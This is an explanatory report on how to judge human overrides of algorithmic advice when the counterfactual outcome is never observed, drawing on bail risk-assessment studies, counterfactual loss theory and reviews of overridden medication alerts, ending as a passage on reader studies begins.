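# Judging human overrides of AI recommendations when the counterfactual is never observed

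## What is an override, and which outcome goes unrecorded?

Judges, doctors and loan officers often decide cases with advice from a computer. The advice may come from a machine-learning model or from something much simpler. American courts mostly use simple risk assessment tools, which add up points for things like age and past convictions to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude that most such tools around the world still use older statistical methods. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 count that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use them. This report calls both kinds of tool AI because the problem is the same for both.

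The person makes the final decision and often overrides the AI's advice. It is hard to find out whether an override was wise, because no one sees what would have happened if the person had followed the advice. If a judge jails a defendant whom the tool advised releasing, neither the judge nor anyone who later audits the judge will learn whether that defendant would have turned up in court.

### From prediction to override

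A prediction is an estimate, such as a 20% chance that a defendant will offend if released. A recommendation is the decision the AI advises in a particular case, such as release. Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a prediction into a recommendation, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this choice is normative. Data cannot settle whether a 20% or a 45% risk should count as high. Under the general rule in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the AI recommends release if a(X) ≤ s, where X is the information on file, a(X) is the risk score, and s is a cut-off that reflects how willing the tool's designer is to release people.

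Dane County, Wisconsin, formally separates risk scoring from the recommendation. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) turns nine facts about age and criminal history into three risk scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a second formula, which combines those scores with factors such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. The formula then recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit. Another county could therefore use the same scores and make a different recommendation.

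A change in Kentucky law showed that a recommendation affects judges' decisions separately from the risk score it is based on. Judges there already saw whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but received no advice. In June 2011 the legislature recommended no money bail for low and moderate scores and left the scoring unchanged. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) reports that before the law, judges had let only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants go without money bail. Afterwards, lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off and did not change for those just above it, where the law gave no advice. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the study behind McKay's article, puts the rise at 30–40% for marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges can now share the blame with the legislature if a release goes wrong.

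An override is a human decision that differs from the recommendation the human saw. Before June 2011, a Kentucky judge could disagree with a risk score, but there was no recommendation to override. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial in which a judge received the PSA's advice in a randomly chosen subset of cases. Without the advice, the judge's decision differed from what the PSA would have recommended in 284 of 943 cases, about 30%. With it, the two differed in 232 of 948, about 24%. Only the 232 are overrides, because the judge hadn't seen a recommendation in the other 284. Nobody knew about those 284 disagreements at the time, and there were so many that most overrides are probably decisions the judge would have made without the advice.

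An override is harsh if the human intervenes when the AI advised against it, as when a judge detains a defendant the tool advised releasing. It is lenient if the human doesn't intervene when the AI advised it, as when a judge releases a defendant the tool advised detaining. The same distinction applies in medicine, though the labels fit a little awkwardly. If a tool advises against a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat and the doctor prescribes one anyway, the override is harsh. If the tool advises the drug and the doctor doesn't prescribe it, the override is lenient.

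Judges reject advice to detain far more readily than advice to release. In the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, in a large mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. Judges in Dane County similarly overrode 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond. But the mid-Atlantic tool advised release in about 84% of cases, so on a rough count, judges there overrode it to detain someone slightly more often than to release someone. In bail, overrides to detain are the ones that leave the important outcome unrecorded.

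A judge may depart from the AI's advice because they want a different threshold, or because they have private information, meaning something they knew about the case that the AI did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. Private information can also be in a written report. Angelova and colleagues reproduce one from a judge's desk that describes a homeless defendant, charged with endangering the welfare of children, with evidence of mental illness, and the algorithm used none of this. Private information need not be useful. Angelova and colleagues extend the term to cover whether the local football team won that week, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi would class as noise. Overrides can therefore add knowledge or error. Angelova and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm, but any such conclusion requires first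 dealing with outcomes that never took place.

### Potential outcomes and selective labels

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe the difficulty. Let D = 1 if the human intervenes in a case and D = 0 if not. Y(1) is the outcome with the intervention, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Each is coded 1 if the result is bad and 0 if it is good. Both potential outcomes exist before anyone decides, but afterwards we observe only Y(D), the outcome under the decision taken. The other is the counterfactual outcome. Liu and colleagues call this problem by its usual name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". After an override, the counterfactual outcome is always the one that would have followed from the AI's advice.

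How much the missing outcome matters depends on the setting. A radiologist might call a shadow on a scan benign after the AI flagged it as a tumour. If every patient then has a biopsy, the results show whether the override was right, because the radiologist's decision doesn't affect whether the tumour was there. But that is a big assumption. Where doctors order biopsies only after a suspicious reading, the benign calls go unchecked. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists healthcare, along with loans, admissions and criminal justice, as a field in which decision-makers learn the outcome for only some of the people they assess.

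In lending and bail, only one of the two possible decisions leads to an outcome that shows whether it was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved an applicant the AI would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right. There was no such record when the officer refused an applicant the AI would have approved, because no loan was made.

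Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when they exist only for cases that received one particular decision. The labeled cases are not a random sample, because the decision-makers under study picked them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, credits the criminologists Bushway and Smith with a similar observation in 2007. Private information makes the problem worse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the judge who determines which outcomes appear in the data may be acting on facts that do not appear there.

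A defendant in jail cannot skip court, so at bail Y(1) is known to be 0 without being observed, and only Y(0) is in doubt. Kleinberg and colleagues call the problem one-sided because they can say with confidence what would have happened if a released defendant had been jailed, but not if a jailed one had been released. A lenient override at bail therefore leaves nothing essential unrecorded, while a harsh one prevents the outcome that could show whether it was right. McKay adds that this asymmetry may itself push judges and lenders towards harshness, since only their lenient decisions can visibly go wrong.

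Treatment is harder, because each decision changes the outcome and neither potential outcome is known in advance. If a patient takes the blood thinner and has no stroke, the drug may have prevented one, or the patient might not have had one anyway. If a patient goes without it and has a stroke, the drug might not have prevented it. Judging the prescription requires the difference between Y(1) and Y(0), and overrides in both directions leave one of the two unobserved. Liu and colleagues distinguish choosing people by their baseline risk, the average of Y(0) among people like them, from choosing those for whom the intervention would change most. These may not be the same people, so high risk is no substitute for the difference between Y(1) and Y(0).

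According to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), treatment decisions after a cardiac arrest determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed, and whether an outcome is observed can depend on the same forecasts that a model is meant to support.

Bail decisions become more like treatment decisions when judges have milder options than jail. Supervised release can mean an electronic monitor in one county and a counsellor in another, and Liu and colleagues describe the evidence on its effects as mixed. Cash bail also differs from jail, since some people pay it and go home. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this problem by assessing only how well each decision matched Y(0), the behaviour expected from a defendant on a signature bond.

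### A thousand defendants

To illustrate the one-sided case, suppose an AI advises on 1,000 defendants, recommending release for 800 and detention for 200. The judge detains 80 of the 800 and releases 80 of the 200. The judge therefore releases 800 people, the same number the AI recommended, so they disagree only about which people to release.

| AI's advice | Judge's decision | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
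|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 720 | 108 (15%) |
| Release | Detain (harsh override) | 80 | u, never seen |
| Detain | Release (lenient override) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Detain | Detain | 120 | never seen |

Of the 800 people the judge released, 108 + 24 = 132 offended, a rate of 16.5%. If the judge had always followed the AI, 720 of these people would still have gone free, along with the 80 whom the judge jailed against the AI's recommendation. If u of those 80 would have offended, the AI's rate is (108 + u)/800. The outcomes of the 120 people in the bottom row are also missing, but they don't affect the comparison because the judge and the AI would treat those people alike.

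The records don't determine u. It could be anywhere from 0, which gives the AI a misconduct rate of 13.5%, to 80, which gives 23.5%. The judge's rate of 16.5% lies between the two. In effect, the judge jailed 80 people the AI would have released and released 80 others in their place, 24 of whom offended. The overrides therefore reduced misconduct only if u exceeds 24, or 30% of the 80.

The lenient overrides went wrong at twice the rate of the releases that the AI had advised, and Angelova and colleagues found a gap of about the same size in real cases, 14.8 percentage points. Such a gap shows that the risk score can sort defendants by risk, but not that the judge chose badly. To assess the judge's choices, we have to compare the 80 people set free with the 80 locked up in their place.

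The obvious remedy is to estimate u from people who look similar. The AI advised release for 720 others, and 15% of them offended. If the same rate applies to the 80, u is 12, the AI's rate is 120/800, or 15%, and the judge does worse by 1.5 points. Stevenson and Doleac used this approach in their work on sentencing in Virginia (reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). They assigned detainees the reoffending rate of released people with the same risk score. Kleinberg and colleagues began with a finer version, matching jailed defendants to released ones on many recorded characteristics. They acknowledged that this rests on a strong assumption, which they then examined using other evidence.

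The 15% rate comes from people the judge chose to release. Applying it to people the judge chose to jail assumes that the judge could not tell who was riskier, which is the very thing in question. Real harsh overrides are certainly not a random draw. Angelova and colleagues found that defendants whom judges jailed against advice had more prior arrests and convictions than those released as advised, and were more often on probation or parole. A closer match on recorded facts could correct for those differences, but not for what the judge knew and the file did not contain.

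Angelova and colleagues write the resulting error as the true average of Y(0) among everyone the AI would release, minus the average among the people in that group whom judges released. In the example, this is (108 + u)/800 − 108/720. The error is zero if u is 12. If u is 40, the error is 3.5 percentage points, so a judge who beat the AI by 2 points would appear to lose by 1.5.

A cruder mistake is to use the misconduct column as recorded. In Angelova and colleagues' data, a jailed defendant's misconduct counts as zero because none could occur. Averaging that column over the 800 people whom the AI would release therefore sets u = 0 and gives the AI its lowest possible misconduct rate, 13.5%.

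Filling in the released defendants' rate also penalises skill. Suppose 140 of the 800 would offend if all were released, so the AI's true rate is 17.5%. A judge who chose the 80 harsh overrides at random would jail about 14 of the 140 and leave 126 among the other 720, again 17.5%. The judge in the table would jail 32 and leave 108. If both make the same lenient overrides, the judge who chose at random ends up at 18.75%, 1.25 points worse than the AI, and the judge in the table at 16.5%, one point better. But an analyst who fills in the missing outcomes with the rate among released defendants finds both judges worse than the AI, the first by 1.25 points and the second by 1.5. The better judge scores worse because each offender the judge correctly jails lowers the rate the analyst credits to the AI.

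## What would make an override right?

People who ask whether an override was right may have any of four questions in mind:

- Did this case turn out well?
- Was the override reasonable, given what the person knew at the time?
- Do this person's overrides generally improve results?
- Does the system as a whole work better when people may override the AI?

The outcome of an override doesn't always show whether the decision was reasonable. Suppose a tool puts a defendant's risk of offending at 40%, largely because of two missed court dates, and advises detention. The judge learns that the defendant was in hospital on both dates, and only 10% of defendants with an explanation like that go on to offend. The judge releases the defendant, who then commits a burglary. The override was still reasonable, because a judge who released ten such defendants could expect nine of them not to offend. A judge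 who releases someone with a 60% risk because the local football team won has decided badly, even though four in ten such defendants won't offend.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) cites a poker saying that applies here: "Evaluate the strategy, not the play." An inquiry limited to releases that ended in a crime would find the hospital case and miss the other nine.

We can see a person's strategy only over many cases, and even then we may not know whether a court should allow overrides. A few of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied beat the algorithm, but overrides by all judges together raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the same oversight policy may not be right for every decision-maker.

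Judging the whole system also requires looking at the overrides people don't make. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm can only outperform physicians if it sometimes contradicts them, and that physicians don't know what to do with advice that conflicts with their own beliefs. A hospital could review every override, find each one defensible, and still miss the cases in which doctors accepted bad advice over their own judgment.

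### Values and predictions

An override can be scored for accuracy if the person made it because they disagreed with the AI about who is dangerous, but not if they made it because they wanted a different threshold.

Suppose an AI assesses 100 defendants and gives 60 of them a 10% risk of offending, 20 a 30% risk and 20 a 50% risk. It advises releasing only the first 60, and if its predictions are accurate, 6 of them offend, a rate of 10%. One judge also releases the 20 with a 30% risk, so 12 of 80 offend, or 15%. The judge has a worse record than the AI but agrees with all its predictions. If the county raised the AI's cut-off so that it released 80 people, it would release the same 80 and have the same 15% rate. The judge's decision frees 20 more people and leads to 6 more offences, and outcome data cannot settle whether that trade-off is right.

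Another judge also releases 80 people, but releases ten from the 50% group in place of ten from the 30% group because of something that isn't in the file. If 5 of those ten offend, as the AI predicts, 14 of the 80 offend in total, or 17.5%. If only 1 does, the total is 10 of the 80, or 12.5%, and the judge has done better than the AI. This is why Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

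That comparison accounts for a general preference for more or fewer releases, but not for values that vary from case to case. A judge who thinks jail is worse for the parent of a small child than for other people will release some riskier parents, and will look like a poor forecaster at any release rate. Angelova and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that, by law, bail judges are supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the results were similar within groups defined by race, age, education and the severity of the charge.

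When people override advice more often for some groups than for others, it is hard to tell whether they are acting on values or predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from algorithmic advice in sentencing. A judge might treat young defendants differently because he or she assesses their risk differently, believes prison harms them more, or is simply biased.

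Following the advice is also ambiguous, because the decision-maker may not agree with it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decision-makers who are worse off whenever they depart from a recommendation. A judge who fears repercussions may jail a defendant as advised while privately believing that the risk is lower than the AI predicts.

### The loss and the confusion matrix

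Ben-Michael and colleagues make the values explicit by assigning a loss to each kind of error. They use a confusion matrix, a table that compares decisions with the truth, which here is Y(0).

| | No intervention (D = 0) | Intervention (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Would go well without it, Y(0) = 0 | True negative: loss 0 | False positive: loss ℓ |
| Would go badly without it, Y(0) = 1 | False negative: loss 1 | True positive: loss 0 |

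The expected loss of a way of deciding is then

R = (share of cases that are false negatives) + ℓ × (share that are false positives).

If ℓ = 1, the two errors are equally bad and R is the share of wrong decisions. If ℓ is below 1, releasing someone who offends is worse than jailing someone who would not have offended.

The choice of ℓ also fixes the cut-off between release and detention. For a defendant with risk p, release has an expected loss of p and detention has an expected loss of ℓ(1 − p), so detention is better when p is above ℓ/(1 + ℓ). A county that detains everyone above a 20% risk is acting as if ℓ were 0.25, which makes jailing four people who would not offend as bad as releasing one who would. A 45% cut-off implies that ℓ is about 0.8.

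In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, u of the 80 harsh overrides and 24 of the 80 lenient ones involved people who would offend if released. The judge therefore has 24 − u more false negatives than the AI. The judge wrongly jails 80 − u people through harsh overrides, while the AI would wrongly jail 56 of the people the judge released, so the judge also has 24 − u more false positives. The total difference in loss is (1 + ℓ)(24 − u). Changing ℓ changes the size of this difference but not its sign, so people with quite different values should agree on whether the overrides helped.

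They would no longer all agree if the judge and the AI released different numbers of people. Suppose the judge had made only the 80 lenient overrides. These would add 24 false negatives and remove 56 false positives, so they would reduce the loss only if ℓ is above 24/56, or about 0.43. Two people who knew every fact about these cases could still disagree about whether the overrides were right, if one put ℓ above 0.43 and the other put it below.

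### When both potential outcomes matter

The matrix ignores Y(1). This is harmless when the decision is whether to jail someone who might miss a court date, because Y(1) is always 0, but it is more of a problem in medicine. A doctor who prescribes a blood thinner to a patient who will have a stroke with or without it gets credit for a true positive, even though the drug didn't prevent the stroke. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on both potential outcomes, and say that accounting for both requires stronger assumptions.

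Two potential outcomes give four types of case. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, name them for a judge choosing between release and cash bail:

- **Safe**, (Y(0), Y(1)) = (0, 0): no new crime either way.
- **Preventable**, (1, 0): a new crime only if the judge releases the defendant without bail.
- **Hopeless**, (1, 1): a new crime either way.
- **Backlash**, (0, 1): a new crime only if the judge imposes bail, perhaps because a few days in jail cost the defendant a job.

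In the matrix, bail counts as a false positive for both safe and backlash defendants, although it causes a crime only in the backlash case. It counts as a true positive for both preventable and hopeless defendants, although it prevents a crime only in the preventable case.

A *counterfactual loss* depends on both potential outcomes, so it can treat each of the four types differently. For example, it can express "first, do no harm" by counting a death caused by a drug as worse than a death the drug would have prevented. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a sensible way to make decisions.

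Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrate their objection with a game of Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7, independently of the first. Anyone would choose the second. Switching to it has a 6/42 chance of saving a player whom the first gun would have killed, and a 5/42 chance of killing one whom the first would have spared. Under a rule that counts causing a death twice as much as preventing one, the player should therefore stay with the first gun, even though it is more likely to kill.

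Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply by applying the same numbers to bail decisions. Cash bail would prevent a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and cause one for about 12%. A judge who gives extra weight to harm done by the state could reasonably prefer release, even though it would lead to slightly more rearrests. They also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as they are defined over all the potential outcomes and not just the one that occurs.

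The proof shows that a judge can hold these values consistently, but not that the values are wise in every setting. Gelman and Mikhaeil's explanation of the difference seems right to me for roulette. The risk there comes from the spin of the cylinder, so switching guns sacrifices no particular kind of person. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes that each fail in people with a different genetic condition, so switching antidotes sacrifices one group to save another. Bail probably lies between the two, since offending depends partly on lasting circumstances and partly on chance.

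*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises a different problem, which is that comparing options in pairs can rank them in a circle. In its constructed tuberculosis example, one option ranks at least as high as another if switching to it would help at least as many patients as it harmed. By this rule, strong antibiotics rank at least as high as no treatment, and weak antibiotics at least as high as strong ones, yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Koch and colleagues find that such circles can arise when the comparison changes with the pair of options on offer, and they show how to avoid them. Following or rejecting a yes-or-no recommendation can't produce a circle because there are only two options.

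### Which losses can we estimate?

A loss can be perfectly coherent and still be impossible to estimate. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out exactly which counterfactual losses researchers can learn about under a pair of conditions called *strong ignorability*:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes, as if the judge had tossed a weighted coin.
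- **Overlap.** Every kind of case had a real chance of receiving each decision.

An experiment that assigned decisions at random would meet both conditions. Ordinary overrides meet the first only if the human's private information is unrelated to the outcome. The theorem therefore describes what we could learn if both conditions held.

In those circumstances we can learn how often cases of each kind go badly without the intervention, and how often they go badly with it. We can't learn how the two outcomes go together in the same person, because nobody receives both decisions. Koch and Imai prove that we can learn the difference in expected loss between any two decision rules if and only if the loss is *additive*, meaning that we can write it as

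ℓ(d; y₀, y₁) = w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁) + v(y₀, y₁).

Here d is the decision, and y₀ and y₁ are the outcomes without and with the intervention. Each of the first two terms involves only one potential outcome, so its average depends only on rates we can learn. The last term may involve both, but it doesn't depend on the decision, so it cancels when we compare two rules. To learn the expected loss of a single rule, and not just the difference between the expected losses of two rules, we need a loss that can be written without the last term.

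An additive loss might add 1 for each crime, 0.1 for each use of cash bail, and a further 0.2 for regret if a defendant given bail would have behaved without it. The loss becomes non-additive if we add another 1 whenever bail causes a crime. The table shows how much bail adds to the loss for each type of defendant, and how many of each type live in two imaginary counties.

| Type | Added by bail, additive loss | Added by bail, non-additive loss | County A | County B |
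|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50 | 30 |
| Preventable | −0.9 | −0.9 | 30 | 50 |
| Hopeless | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Backlash | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 20 |

In both counties, 50 of the 100 defendants would offend if released and 20 if given bail, so even a perfect randomized trial would give the same results in each. Under the additive loss, giving everyone bail instead of releasing everyone reduces the total loss by 10 in both counties. Under the non-additive loss, it reduces the total by 10 in County A and increases it by 10 in County B, so we couldn't use the trial results to determine which policy is right for a given county.

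The same reasoning explains why we can estimate only additive losses. A group that is half safe and half hopeless has a 50% crime rate under either decision, and so does a group that is half preventable and half backlash. We cannot distinguish these groups using outcome data, so a loss we can estimate must favour bail equally in both. The additive loss does, because the added losses for safe and hopeless defendants sum to 0.4, and so do those for preventable and backlash defendants. With the extra penalty, the second sum is 1.4, so this loss fails the requirement. Koch and Imai show that for two decisions and two outcomes this equality is the only requirement.

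We can avoid the problem by assuming that the intervention never causes a bad outcome. Then there are no backlash cases, and every counterfactual loss becomes additive. In the example, we could infer from the two crime rates that we were in County A. The assumption is safe for jail and missed court dates, but for a drug with dangerous side effects, it ignores the harm that the loss was meant to capture.

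Additivity is also more restrictive than it first appears. Koch and Imai show that when there are only two possible decisions, every additive counterfactual loss ranks decision rules exactly as some ordinary loss does. An ordinary loss depends only on the decision taken and its actual result. For example, the regret of 0.2 for needless bail has the same effect on the ranking as a bonus of 0.2 for each release that goes well.

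With three options, a loss that includes regret can favor a different decision from an ordinary loss. In one of Koch and Imai's examples, 60% of defendants would offend if released, 55% would under supervision and none would in detention. The loss is 1 for a crime, 0.03 for supervision and 0.3 for detention. The expected losses are therefore 0.60 for release, 0.58 for supervision and 0.30 for detention, so detention is best. If the loss also includes enough regret for detaining people who would have behaved under a milder option, release becomes best. This loss is still additive, but no ordinary loss gives the same rankings in every population.

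### The triage score

Imai and colleagues propose replacing the usual risk score, which estimates the chance that Y(0) = 1, with a *triage score* based on this theory. A triage score would estimate the chance that a defendant belongs to each of the four types. The court would then assign a utility (a loss with its sign reversed) to each decision for each type and choose the decision with the highest expected utility. A risk score is the special case in which types with the same Y(0) get the same utilities. The paper sets out the framework but does not build a score for any actual court.

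Imai and colleagues applied the framework to data from a trial in four Utah counties that randomized whether judges saw the PSA. Most overrides were harsher than the PSA's advice. Judges who saw the PSA imposed cash bail against its advice in 46.1% of all cases and released defendants against its advice in 5.6%.

Whether the judges did better with or without the PSA depended on the assumed utilities. Judges who saw it imposed bail less often, so they looked better as the assumed harm of bail rose. Adding a little regret for needless bail tended to widen the range of assumed harm over which the PSA seemed to help, but this effect weakened as the regret grew.

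These results require the utilities to be additive, which rules out a special penalty for crimes that bail itself causes. Someone also has to choose the utilities, which means setting eight numbers even with only two decisions and two outcomes. Imai and colleagues reduce that number with simplifying rules, such as giving release and bail the same relative weight in costs and in regrets.

The name "triage score" may also be an overstatement. With additive utilities, the calculation needs only the crime rates under each decision, so it can't show which defendants are preventable and which are hopeless. And because the Utah analysis has only two decisions, an ordinary loss function could have produced the same rankings. The calculation's practical advantage over a risk score is that it counts what happens after bail as well as after release.

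The method also needs overlap and unconfounded decisions, and unconfoundedness is the harder condition to meet in a study of overrides. Imai and colleagues have good reason to assume it in Utah, because judges there decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the material the judges saw, including the arresting officers' sworn statements. In most courts, a judge also hears from lawyers and sees the defendant. Unconfoundedness fails if the judge overrides the AI because of something useful that never reaches the file, and those overrides are the most likely to improve on the AI's advice.

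## Can expert reviewers tell whether an override was right?

The most direct way to judge an override is to show the case to experts and ask whether the override was right. Researchers have done this for more than twenty years with medication alerts, which warn doctors that a drug they are ordering may interact with another drug, set off an allergy or strain the kidneys. A doctor who prescribes the drug anyway makes a harsh override.

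These alerts follow fixed rules, such as a list of drug pairs that doctors should not combine. They are much cruder than current AI, so we can learn little about modern systems from the share of alerts that doctors were right to reject. The studies are useful mainly for their method, which a hospital could easily apply to AI advice.

### How researchers review overrides

A typical study has four steps:

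1. Researchers draw a sample of overridden alerts from the hospital's records.
2. A group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses writes criteria for an appropriate override.
3. Two reviewers apply the criteria to each patient's chart, and a third person helps settle disagreements.
4. In some studies, reviewers also search the charts for adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a drug.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides, only five of which looked at adverse events. Across the studies, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts alone, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 84%.

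Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. They took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. A panel rated 338 of these 496 overrides (68.2%) as appropriate. The ratings depended more on the drugs than on the patient, because the panel treated whole classes of drug combinations as inappropriate, such as those that risk a sharp fall in blood pressure.

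Slight and colleagues then read the charts for the 338 appropriate overrides to see whether the doctors had done what they said they would, such as adjusting a dose. The doctors had done so in 214 cases. If only those overrides count as appropriate, the rate falls from 68.2% to 43.1%.

In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) looked more closely at individual patients. Their reviewers checked each patient's kidney function over the previous six months, searched the notes for evidence supporting the doctor's stated reason, and looked at whether the doctor had already tried a substitute. They judged 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) appropriate. In most of these, the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily or was close to the alert's threshold.

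These rates depend heavily on how researchers choose and rate the cases. Poly and colleagues list another study of outpatients over the same three years, by many of the same researchers. It rated 12% of interaction overrides appropriate, compared with Slight and colleagues' 68.2%, and 12% of kidney overrides, compared with Cho and colleagues' 29.4%. The samples differed, but Slight and colleagues had chosen the most frequent overriders, whose overrides we might expect to be appropriate less often. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the reviewers counted as appropriate.

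### Do inappropriate overrides cause more harm?

If reviewers' ratings are informative, patients should fare worse after overrides rated inappropriate. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study that found this. Two pharmacists rated 2,448 overrides in six units and judged about four in five appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the ratings, then looked for adverse drug events and found 16.5 potential or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

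The two figures match the simple averages of the rates for five types of alert:

- Inappropriate: (11.5 + 11.4 + 17.6 + 11.1 + 30.8) / 5 = 16.5
- Appropriate: (0.6 + 2.0 + 11.1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 2.74

This averaging gives the 21 overrides of alerts about elderly patients the same weight as the 1,806 overrides of interaction alerts. But the gap also appears for interaction alerts alone, where the rates were 11.4 and 2.0.

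The study compares average Y(1), the outcome with the drug, between inappropriate and appropriate overrides. The gap still isn't the effect of overriding, because nobody observed Y(0), the outcome if the doctor had heeded the alert.

Suppose 16 of 100 patients have an event after an inappropriate override, but 14 of them would have had it without the drug. Suppose also that 3 of 100 patients have an event after an appropriate override, and 1 of them would have had it anyway. Each group of overrides then caused two events per 100 patients, even though the event rate was more than five times as high after inappropriate overrides.

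This is a real concern in the intensive care study, where most interaction alerts were for drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a heartbeat measurement that signals a risk of dangerous rhythms when it is long. The pharmacists judged overrides partly by the patient's QT interval before the drug, and the other reviewers counted a later interval above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event. A patient who starts with a long interval is therefore more likely to have an override rated inappropriate and to pass 500 milliseconds whether or not they receive the drug. The one patient with a life-threatening event had arrived at the hospital with an interval of 535 milliseconds.

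The researchers adjusted for age, sex and the severity of organ failure, but not for the starting QT interval. They also classed 52 of the 56 events as only potentially due to the drug.

Even a perfect estimate of the extra adverse drug events would measure only the harm from overriding. A doctor who follows an alert may leave a patient in pain or with an untreated infection, and neither counts as an adverse drug event. To decide whether the override was right, we'd need to weigh the drug's harm against its benefit.

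### Accepted alerts

A sample of overrides also leaves out the alerts that doctors accepted, including any they should have rejected.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, including both 200 that doctors had overridden according to the computer log and 182 that they had not. Only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. The proportion was nearly the same for alerts that doctors had apparently accepted (7.7%) as for those they had overridden (7%).

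One reason is that the log's record of what doctors had done was often wrong. Many had cancelled an order after an alert and then placed it again within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these as overrides too, which brought the total to 355 of 382.

The reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but a doctor who ignored every alert without reading it would have scored about the same, because 92.7% of the alerts were irrelevant. The 28 relevant alerts are a better test, and doctors wrongly rejected 15 of them. In another eight cases, doctors wrongly followed an irrelevant alert, errors that a review limited to overrides would have missed.

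Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system may be higher.

### Hindsight and agreement

Reviewers may learn more from the chart than the doctor knew at the time. Slight et al. and Cho et al. both examined records from the date of the alert onwards. They needed these records to check whether doctors had followed up, but reviewers could also see how the patient fared. They may judge the same risky prescription more harshly if the patient collapsed than if nothing went wrong.

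The chart can also contain too little. A doctor may learn from a patient that he took the same two drugs together for years, and never write it down. Poly and colleagues note that the accuracy of these reviews depends entirely on what is in the chart. An override can therefore look unsupported to reviewers when the information that made it right was never recorded.

Researchers often point to agreement between reviewers as a sign that the ratings are sound. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

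κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Poly and colleagues report values from 0.79 to 0.97, which they call excellent. But reviewers can agree because they are following the same rule, whether or not the rule is a good one. Cho and colleagues revised their criteria until they agreed on over 90% of 50 trial cases, and only then measured a kappa of 0.93 on the main sample. The kappa of 0.84 in Slight and colleagues' study measures agreement on whether doctors did what they had promised, which is easier to agree on than whether the override was wise.

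Agreement was much lower in Seoul, where kappa was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor's response was appropriate. Reviewers can agree on most responses even when kappa is as low as 0.28. If two reviewers each called 92% of responses appropriate, they would agree on about 85% of cases by chance (0.92² + 0.08²), and a kappa of 0.28 would correspond to agreement on about 89%. But most of that agreement would arise because both reviewers rarely objected. They would often disagree about which responses were inappropriate, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

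### Tests with a known answer

Reader studies avoid much of this trouble. In these studies, clinicians diagnose images with and without AI advice. The researchers already have a diagnosis for each image, so they can check whether following the advice would have been right.

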